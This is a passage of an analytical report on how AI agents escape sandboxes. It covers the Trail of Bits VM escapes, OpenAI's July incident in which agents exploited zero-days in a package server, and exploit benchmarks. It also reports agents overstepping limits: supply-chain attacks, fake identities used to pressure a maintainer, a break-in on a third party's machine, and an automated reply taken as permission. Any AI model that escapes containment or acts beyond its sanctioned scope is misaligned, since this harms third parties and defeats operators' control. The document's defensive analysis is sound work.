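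### How quickly people exploit flaws

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time from a flaw's patch to the first known attack on it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the latest mean at an estimated −7 days, so attacks came a week before the patch on average. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values as 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024.

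The mean combines zero-days with known flaws, so these figures don't show that patching has stopped working. Suppose half of all exploited flaws are zero-days attacked 30 days before the patch, and the other half are known flaws attacked 16 days after it. The mean would be −7 days, but an operator who patched within two weeks would avoid every attack on a known flaw. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business servers.

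Figures that cover only known flaws would be more useful to the operator. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, cites a Google analysis of flaws that were already public. Attackers exploited 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. On those numbers, an operator who patches after a week instead of a month roughly halves the share of flaws that attackers exploit before the operator patches them. StackHawk doesn't say which year the data cover, and the analysis wasn't specific to hypervisors.

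Other 2026 reports describe faster exploitation. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) describes a four-year study of more than 10,000 organisations. The organisations increased the number of flaw records they closed 6.5-fold, but the average time to exploit still fell to −1 day.

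People caused most of this acceleration. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. An operator who relies on RAND's figures, which end in 2016, may therefore underestimate human attackers as well as agents.

In June the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes, and ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws faster. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* gives the new limit as three days, so an attacker who needs one day to develop an exploit would still have two days to use it.

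Evidence on how fast an AI system can build an exploit is thinner. A chart in *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) shows Claude Mythos going from a published flaw to a working exploit in hours, under controlled conditions. It also projects that defenders' average repair time will stay at 55 days in 2026. The chart comes from a personal website and compiles other people's data. If both figures are roughly right, such a model would have almost the whole 55 days to use the exploit before the average repair.

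### The Trail of Bits tests

The Trail of Bits experiment of August 2026 tested an agent against the same host at different levels of patching. The tester was Artem Dinaburg, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*. He ran an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his own computer and told GPT 5.6-Cyber that it was in a capture-the-flag contest and had to break out and read a file. The computer ran Debian 12, a slow-changing version of Linux that is one release behind the current one.

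About an hour into the first attempt, the host froze. The agent had noticed that the kernel was vulnerable to Januscape, built its own exploit and tried it. Trail of Bits counts this as one of its three escapes, although the agent did not get out. Arnold writes that the public exploit code for Januscape also crashes the host, so the agent's exploit had not yet visibly done more than the public one. Dinaburg had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some revision, though this is an expert's prediction and was not demonstrated.

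Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent turned to libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to the network, and combined two flaws in it. Only one had a public identifier, because the developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug. This time the agent escaped, although Dinaburg believed he had fully updated the machine.

For the last attempt on a virtual machine, Dinaburg built QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code and left out every feature he didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours. It first tried a known, unpatched flaw in the host's printing service, but another protection blocked it. It then tried flaws in the processor and found them too unreliable. Finally, it searched the source code for new flaws and escaped using three zero-days and one KVM flaw. The kernel's developers had already fixed the KVM flaw, but Dinaburg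 had not rebuilt the kernel, and Debian 12's version did not include the fix.

He also ran the agent against the microVM Firecracker. The agent did not escape, but it froze the machine through other flaws in the host's kernel, all of which the kernel's developers had already fixed.

| Sandbox | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM on Debian 12 | Known, with a fix that Dinaburg had not installed | Host crashed, no completed escape |
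| The same VM, fully updated | Known, with fixes that Debian 12 did not include | Escape |
| VM with QEMU and its libraries built from the latest source | Three zero-days, and one fixed flaw that Debian 12's kernel still had | Escape |
| Firecracker | Kernel flaws that Debian 12's kernel still had | Host crashed, no escape |

Several conditions favoured the agent. Dinaburg ran it on the host, with a connection into the virtual machine, because he expected crashes that would have interrupted an agent running inside. He accepted that it might cheat, since he could check any final exploit. Running on the host may also have helped the agent learn about the host, such as that he had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. That setting does not explain the last escape, because the agent stopped trying to exploit the processor before it found the flaws it used.

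Dinaburg's restarts after each crash, which he describes as his main job, helped the agent more. The test also involved one person and one computer, and Trail of Bits gives no success rate. SC Media's article adds no independent confirmation because it summarises another outlet's account of the same test.

Even so, the completed escapes show that an updated virtual machine is not enough to hold every agent. They are weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed. They also make a one-day attacker seem more plausible, since the agent took about half a day to find new flaws and turn them into an escape.

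### Which flaws faster patching removes

Installing updates sooner removes flaws like Januscape, which had a fix that the operator had not applied. No operator could have patched Januscape when its finder used it to win Google's bounty, because it was still a zero-day, but by August a routine update would have fixed it.

Dinaburg's updates made no difference to the libslirp flaws. A distribution such as Debian takes software from many developers and decides which later fixes to deliver to users of an older version. OSV's *CVE-2026-9539* (2026), an entry in a public database, shows that the flaw with an identifier became public on June 24, rated medium severity. Debian's *CVE-2026-9539* records a fix for Debian 13 but marks the Debian 12 fix as postponed, with the note "Minor issue".

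That judgement was reasonable for the flaw on its own. The flaw leaks memory from a program on the host, which does not by itself give an attacker control. It also requires high privileges inside the virtual machine, so an intruder who had broken into an ordinary account could not use it. But an agent usually has those privileges from the start, and Dinaburg's agent had a second flaw to combine with the leak. Distributions set priorities with typical attackers in mind, so they may delay fixes that matter for containing agents.

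Trail of Bits concludes that "a distribution with rapid updates is now a requirement". Moving to Debian 13 would have helped with the June flaw, but Debian lists four other libslirp flaws as fixed in its development versions but not in Debian 12 or 13. A fifth affects Debian 13 but not Debian 12. An operator who wants every fix immediately has to build the software from its developers' latest source, as Dinaburg did for QEMU. That newer code is less tested and can contain new flaws.

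An operator cannot patch a zero-day, because there is no fix to install. The operator can only give the agent less code to attack, add another barrier or stop the attempt. Trail of Bits did not test whether the three zero-days would have been enough to get out if Dinaburg's host had been running the newest kernel, which lacks the KVM flaw. The agent might have needed another flaw to replace it.

Patching is worthwhile even if some agents can find zero-days, because many can't. The successful escapes in SandboxEscapeBench all used misconfigurations or flaws that were already public. Removing known flaws would stop a model that can exploit only those, and would make a more capable one spend more of its run searching for new flaws.

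### OpenAI's repairs in July

Repairing one flaw may delay agents only briefly, as happened at OpenAI. After the company's package server failed late on July 4, staff found signs that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5. Over that day and the next, it removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog, the server's developer, on July 6 and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

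OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about within two days, faster than the three-day limit that American agencies now face. But on July 9 agents exploited another zero-day in the server, in the way it stored container images, and on July 13 they exploited one that let them run their own commands on it. Including the flaw behind the administrator takeover in June, agents exploited four previously unknown flaws in one product in under three weeks.

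Repairing one flaw may do little if others remain. Suppose a server has five flaws that each give agents a way out, and agents have an independent 20% chance of finding each one on a given day. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Repairing one flaw lowers this to 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. To bring it to zero, the operator would have to repair all five or remove the server, as OpenAI eventually did.

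The escape from a container on July 19 was a simpler failure, because the flaw was public and a fix existed. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) announced the kernel flaw on July 1. Red Hat released its first fix on July 2 and had fixed all its affected products by July 14. OpenAI's agents noticed that the host machine still had the flaw, retrieved a published exploit, adapted it, and then gained full control of the machine.

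The flaw had been public for 18 days. That figure measures OpenAI's delay in patching, not the agents' speed, because the company doesn't say when the agents began work on the flaw. OpenAI also doesn't name its Linux distribution, which may have received the fix later than Red Hat's customers did. Green may be referring to this flaw when criticizing staff for leaving a long-public kernel flaw in place when they rebuilt the package server. If so, it had been public for less than a week at the time.

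An operator could have fixed two serious flaws with one kernel update. The kernel versions that Corgea, a security company, lists as fixing Januscape are the same ones that the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists for the July 19 flaw.

Waiting for evidence of attacks before patching would have been too slow. According to the university's notice, exploit code was public but nobody had reported real attacks. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) reports that CISA later added the kernel flaw and the container-image flaw from July 9 to its catalogue of flaws known to be exploited. AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) reports that the kernel flaw was listed on August 27, with a repair deadline of August 30. The three-day limit therefore began 57 days after the flaw became public and 39 days after the agents used it.

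### Patching before a run, and AI for defenders

An operator can choose when to start the agent and install every available update first, while a company facing hackers can't choose when they attack. If the run lasts 12 hours and the agent needs a day to build an exploit, it can't use any flaw that becomes public during the run. Even an operator who usually installs updates late would then give the agent no opening by doing so.

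Longer runs restore some of the risk. In a 10-day run without updates, an agent that needs one day to exploit a newly published flaw could use any flaw published in the first nine. If 12 usable flaws become public each year, the chance of at least one in those nine days is about 26%. The operator can reduce this by pausing the run to update the host, but a package server must be updated separately, and a host update can't include fixes that the distribution has not delivered.

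Sometimes the operator can block an attack before a fix arrives. An operator who doesn't nest virtual machines can turn off the feature Januscape depends on. Red Hat offered a similar workaround for the July 19 flaw, but warned that it would break some types of containers and application sandboxes. An agent's task may depend on the feature the operator wants to disable.

Defenders can also use the models they worry about to find and fix flaws. Since the incident, OpenAI has used its own models to search for flaws in critical parts of its infrastructure, and it plans regular automated testing and repair. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to JFrog's fixes for the eight flaws that OpenAI staff are credited with finding. These fixes also protect other companies that run the same server and install the update.

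In the Trail of Bits test, the agent found six flaws that had no fix at the time, including three that it didn't use in its escape. When Trail of Bits published its account, developers had fixed two of the six. One of those fixes had not yet reached the stable versions of the kernel, which most people run.

When defenders find a flaw, operators also have to patch it before attackers use it. An AI-powered testing tool from the security company Theori found Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to daily.dev, it potentially affected every mainstream Linux kernel built since 2017, and one published exploit worked unchanged on four distributions. CISA ordered federal agencies to patch by May 15 after it learned of real attacks. The discovery made updated machines safer, but it put operators who delayed the fix at risk from attackers who could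 never have found the flaw themselves.

None of these cases shows how many days AI takes off the wait for a fix, and an operator would need that figure to recalculate how long a flaw stays open to attack. The benefit is clearest for software the operator wrote, such as a proxy that only its own agents use. If a model finds a flaw there, the operator can fix it before the next run without announcing it, waiting for a distribution to ship the fix, or giving outside attackers a head start.

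## Breadth of security knowledge

People who break isolation software usually specialise. Someone who can attack KVM may know little about the library that connects a VM to the network, and a Kubernetes expert may never have written a kernel exploit. A language model's training text covers all of these areas and includes source code, vulnerability reports and published exploits. If the model can apply this material, one agent may attack a sandbox with a breadth of knowledge that an operator would otherwise expect only from a team.

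This claim combines three abilities, and the human record is a better guide to some than to others. First, an agent may know many published flaws. The record already lists those, so this knowledge changes only the chance that an attacker recognises the one an operator has left open. Second, an agent may combine weak flaws in different components. The record helps less with this because databases and bounties mostly rate flaws one at a time. Debian, for example, rated a flaw a "minor issue" that later contributed to an escape in the Trail of Bits test. Third, an agent may find new flaws, which the record can't list.

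Breadth matters most when an escape needs several flaws. Suppose an escape needs one flaw in a VM's emulated devices and another in the host's kernel. A device specialist has a 10% chance of finding the first and a 0.1% chance of finding the second, so the chance of finding both is 0.01%. An agent with a 5% chance of finding each has a 0.25% chance of finding both, 25 times the specialist's chance. If the device flaw were enough by itself, the specialist would be twice as likely as the agent to find it.

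Two specialists working together, one for each component, would have a 1% chance, four times the agent's. (All these numbers are invented.) Evidence from well-chosen teams therefore needs little correction for breadth, while evidence from lone researchers may need a large one. But such teams are rare and expensive, and every run of a capable agent starts with the same broad knowledge.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

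An agent that has read about a flaw can't necessarily exploit it. To separate knowing about a flaw from being able to exploit it, Marchand and colleagues repeated their container-escape tasks with a hint that revealed the planted flaw or its general type. They used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models in their original test.

In runs of under 100,000 tokens, the hint greatly sped up both models, so finding the flaw had been a large part of the early work. In longer runs, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks and greatly reduced the number of tokens it needed, but GPT-5 did about as well as it had without the hint.

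Opus 4.5 could evidently exploit some flaws it had failed to find. GPT-5's result suggests that, given enough tokens, it either found a flaw unaided or could not exploit it even when told what it was. Another explanation, from Marchand and colleagues, is that GPT-5 gathers useful information about its surroundings while it searches, and a hint may narrow that search too soon. Either way, telling GPT-5 about the flaw was not enough. Two models and 18 planted flaws are too few to show whether finding or exploiting flaws is harder in general.

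AI models can quickly become better at exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. An operator who had judged the older model harmless because it rarely finished an exploit would have had little warning of this improvement.

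*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation on a larger scale, with 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code with privileges it should not have, and prove this by retrieving a hidden piece of text. In the main test, each model had one attempt at each task, lasting up to two hours, with standard defences switched off.

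Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with defences such as randomised memory locations switched on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21.

The kernel tasks are the most relevant to containers, because the agent starts in a restricted process and has to take over the kernel to get out. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 without the defences and 8 with them, while Mythos Preview solved 12 and 3. Even when given a known kernel flaw, a leading model in May 2026 usually could not take over the kernel within two hours.

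Those counts include only exploits of the flaw the researchers supplied. Across all flaws, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text in 226 tasks (69 through a different flaw) and GPT-5.5 in 210 (90 through a different flaw). Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the supplied one. Sometimes it decided the supplied flaw was unusable and searched the program for others. An operator doesn't care which flaw an agent escapes through, so the larger counts are the better guide to containment.

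In a test closer to what an attacker with a good memory could do, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick the promising ones. It picked 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. That is a much higher rate than its 12 out of 193 in ExploitGym, probably in part because it could choose its targets and combine them with other flaws. An agent on a neglected host can do the same, and it has more options when the host has more unpatched flaws.

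ExploitGym's scores have risen since May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which accompanied the model's release in September 2026, gives these figures:

| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, in a version with fewer safeguards | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Mythos Preview's 157 tasks in May equal 17.5%. The comparison is only approximate because OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, although it says this made little difference.

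Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task and acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, Astra would have solved about 61% of the rest.

A high score may also come partly from memory. To check, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39%, compared with 100% on ExploitBench, an established benchmark of older flaws. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws, but the new ones may also be harder, and OpenAI notes that some of the new ones may not be exploitable. Memory is unlikely to explain the 39%, and Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

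No model has mastered everything it has read. In the May results, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. Between them, the models solved 239 tasks, a count that includes some longer runs. Testing a sandbox with one company's model therefore shows an operator only part of what another company's model might do to it.

### People and agents on the same targets

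None of these benchmarks shows how people would do on the same tasks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. Six existing agent systems searched the same network, as did ARTEMIS, a system the researchers built to run several agents in parallel. The researchers judged ARTEMIS on its first ten hours. They scored each finding by its severity and the skill it required.

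The best professional scored 111.4. A version of ARTEMIS that used several companies' models came second with 95.2. A version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten professionals. The same model in OpenAI's standard coding tool, Codex, scored 38.6 and beat two. Two of the other existing systems refused the task, and a third stalled early and found nothing. The software around the model evidently affects how well an agent uses its knowledge, so a poor result with a simple tool may understate the risk.

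ARTEMIS missed a flaw that gave control of a Windows machine through a web page, which eight of the ten people found. It struggled with the graphical interface, reported some lesser flaws in the same software and moved on. It also made more false reports than people did. It once reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. But it exploited an old server that everyone else had missed because modern browsers wouldn't open its page. ARTEMIS could do this because it used the command line instead of a browser.

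An agent's trouble with graphical interfaces gives an operator little protection, because attacks on kernels and hypervisors rarely need them. Its false reports of flaws don't give much protection either, because an agent that is trying to escape doesn't need a person to check each report. It finds out whether an exploit works by running it.

The study supports only part of the claim about breadth. The ten people found 49 different valid flaws, and most were each found by only one or two people, so they seem to have known different things or looked in different places. The better version of ARTEMIS found only nine valid flaws, so one agent did not replace the group. But the group had ten times as many hours, and nobody tested ten copies of ARTEMIS.

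The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had trouble recognising flaws, not exploiting them. In ExploitGym, models knew the flaw and usually failed to exploit it. The results differ because the targets were different. A wrong setting or weak password is easy to exploit once an agent notices it, whereas a memory error in a kernel can take hours of further work. Broad knowledge alone therefore threatens an operator's permitted services and settings more than it threatens a hypervisor.

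The comparison has limits. Professional tests usually last one to two weeks, so ten hours may have put people at a disadvantage. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

UK AISI has newer results, though people and models did not compete side by side. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which should take an expert 12 hours. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimated. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. There are few human timings for these six, so their lengths are uncertain, but the tasks were clearly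 too easy to show the limits of the models' abilities.

The institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The steps run across many machines and require different skills, so the simulation tests breadth better than single tasks do. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

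In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, "Cooling Tower", which deals with industrial equipment. No model had completed that range before.

These networks had no security staff and few of the usual defensive tools. The agent started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. For a sandbox operator, the results are mainly evidence of what an agent could do after an escape, or before one if its sandbox contains several connected machines. They do not measure its chance of breaking a hypervisor.

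### New flaws, including some in isolation software

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple search for new flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy checked the reports.

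The researchers say the model found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The researchers also conclude that the model can check files that people skip because they assume somebody else has already checked them. If so, part of the agent's advantage is that it can check every file, regardless of how much it knows about security.

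At least one of the flaws was in isolation software. Mythos Preview found it in a virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs a VM. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent common memory errors, but such programs still have to bypass the language's protections when they deal directly with hardware. The flaw was in code that bypassed them, and a hostile program inside the VM could use it to corrupt the monitor's memory. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use the flaw to disable the host, but Mythos Preview could not build an exploit that escaped the VM.

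Anthropic did not name the software, but on the day it published this account, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a similar flaw in Firecracker, the minimal microVM. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* credits Anthropic with finding the Firecracker flaw, which may or may not be the same one. An attacker with full control inside the microVM, which agents often have, could crash Firecracker and perhaps run code on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) adds that running code on the host would require further conditions, such as a customised kernel inside the microVM. The flaw affects versions from 1.13.0 onward, so it probably arrived with newer code, and even a minimal program gains flaws as its developers add features.

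Mythos Preview also found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. From an ordinary account on the same machine, however, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws, each of little use alone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that this ability to build the parts of an attack and join them together most concerned Anthropic. An agent in a container, like a local user, runs code on the host's kernel, so the failed remote attacks offer its operator little reassurance. A tight system-call filter might have blocked some of the successful local attacks, though.

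Outsiders can't yet check most of these claims, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of security benchmarks. That may be a fair objection to Anthropic's publicity, but it makes matters worse for an operator, because it means models from at least two companies have similar skills.

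A test by an outside company, Irregular, supports the same conclusion. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular gave the model goals to achieve on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. However, it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular had also switched off the browser's sandbox for the JavaScript test, so an attacker facing an ordinary browser would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

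### Feature-rich and minimal sandboxes

Broader security knowledge makes an agent more likely to find a flaw, but only if the sandbox has one that the agent can reach. In a hypothetical example, a narrow specialist has a 1% chance of finding and exploiting each reachable flaw, and a broadly skilled agent has a 10% chance.

| Reachable flaws | Specialist escapes | Agent escapes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
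| 0 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% | 8.4 |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 |

A feature-rich program such as QEMU, with its many emulated devices, belongs near the bottom of the table. The agent's risk is very high, but people also escape fairly often, so the danger is already visible in the human record. A minimal program such as Firecracker belongs near the top. Its human record could look almost perfect even if it had a single reachable flaw, and the agent would then be ten times as likely to escape as one would estimate from that record. Estimates based on the human record therefore need a larger relative correction for minimal software, though the risk itself is much smaller.

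The operator doesn't know which row applies. As with repeated attempts, the agent's chance of escape can't exceed the chance that a reachable flaw exists, however much the agent knows. That limit may be low for a minimal sandbox, but it is 100% for a program with 50 reachable flaws.

Removing features helps even more against an agent that combines weak flaws. Reducing twenty weak flaws to four removes 80% of the flaws but 97% of the possible pairs, from 190 to six, although most pairs would be useless to an attacker. The benefit is smaller if the minimal program relies on a large host kernel, as Firecracker does, because flaws in the kernel can still form pairs.

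Carlini and colleagues expect language models to get through tedious steps quickly, which would also weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack laborious. They think hard barriers will last better, and count the random placement of the kernel in memory as one. That example is doubtful, since Mythos Preview got past this defence by exploiting an additional flaw. Leaving out a device is more reliable, because an agent can't exploit code that isn't there, however much it knows about it.

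## Whether the agent tries to get out

An agent's knowledge, speed and persistence matter only once it starts looking for a way out. Operators can't use evidence about human attackers to estimate how often that will happen, because nearly all of those people had already decided to attack. An agent given another task may never try to leave its sandbox, may try only when it gets stuck, or may look for a way out in every run.

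An operator who takes a success rate from human attackers therefore has to multiply it by the chance that the agent tries. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of serious attempts on a sandbox succeed, independently of each other, and that the operator starts 1,000 runs a week. The operator should expect an escape about every 20 weeks if the agent makes a serious attempt in one run in a thousand, and 50 escapes a week if it makes one in every run.

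### Agents that get stuck

The best evidence on when agents try to get out comes from OpenAI's tests in July 2026, which used the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

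Time probably explains part of that difference, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't may keep working until its budget runs out. OpenAI also reports that agents were more likely to join the board at higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may write while thinking. OpenAI set this far higher for some agents than its customers can. Longer runs can therefore raise the risk of escape in two ways, because the agent has more time to succeed and is more likely to start trying.

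These are a company's figures about its own failure, and the outside investigation did not include checking them. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of the total. The share was probably much higher among agents with impossible tasks, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one.

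OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But impossible tasks are not rare, since any office has dead links, expired passwords and missing files. The agent that attacked the package server on May 8 was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the files linked in it.

Training can also reward an agent for exceeding its bounds. OpenAI describes one agent that had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that drove the July attack. An operator who measures the rate of probing in an early version of a model may therefore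 underestimate the rate in the finished one.

A fourth incident at Anthropic, found after the company's July disclosure, shows what can happen when an agent has no way to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable during a hacking exercise. Anthropic reports that the model tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other targets and broke into a third party's machine. A working way to report that a task can't be done might have prevented the break-in, and would take an operator little effort to provide.

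### Rates in security tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents exceeding their bounds in a test from July 25 to 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

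In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) and had left the internet on so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people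 to get access).

The 21% figure is also less reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

No agent in the 122 runs tried to break out of its virtual machine. By the 3/*n* rule, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. These agents already had internet access, though, and agents in a sealed sandbox might behave differently.

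In September the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages would fit 14, 3 and 0 runs out of 48. If each model had 48 runs, GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as 6%.

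The classifiers were off again, and the internet was simulated. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, so it effectively started out stuck. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

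The institute's percentages count completed attacks, so the models tried at least that often. The percentages also depend on both willingness and skill, so GPT-5.5 may have held back, or it may have tried and failed.

Anthropic made a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests and ran newer models in it. It also set tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox.

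| Test | Model | What the testers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Claude Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned action on the real internet | 21% |
| AISI, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 3% |
| AISI, September | GPT-6 Astra | Completed out-of-scope attack in a simulation | 29.2% |
| AISI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 6.3% |
| AISI, September | GPT-5.5 | The same | 0% |
| Anthropic's replication | Claude Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action in a simulation | About 80% |
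| Anthropic's replication | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | The same | About 30% |

In every test, the operator had asked for some kind of hacking, and the agent went beyond its assigned targets. These figures therefore don't measure how often agents try to escape during ordinary work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the figures are inconsistent with the assumption that current models hardly ever exceed their bounds.

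### Instructions, refusals and giving up

Clear instructions can greatly reduce how often an agent oversteps its limits. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the model's fictional target. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the business was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A firmer note in the operator's instructions cut the rate to zero.

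Mythos 5, by contrast, carried on when Anthropic edited the record of its incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An operator therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

The drop of more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's preliminary tests also involved instructions. The models ran with a commercial product's system prompt (standing instructions) and harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. OpenAI's report names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. It gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. If the starting rate were 30%, a hundredfold drop would leave three attempts in every thousand runs.

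Some models refuse or give up even when the operator tells them to escape. Marchand and colleagues recorded how often this happened in SandboxEscapeBench:

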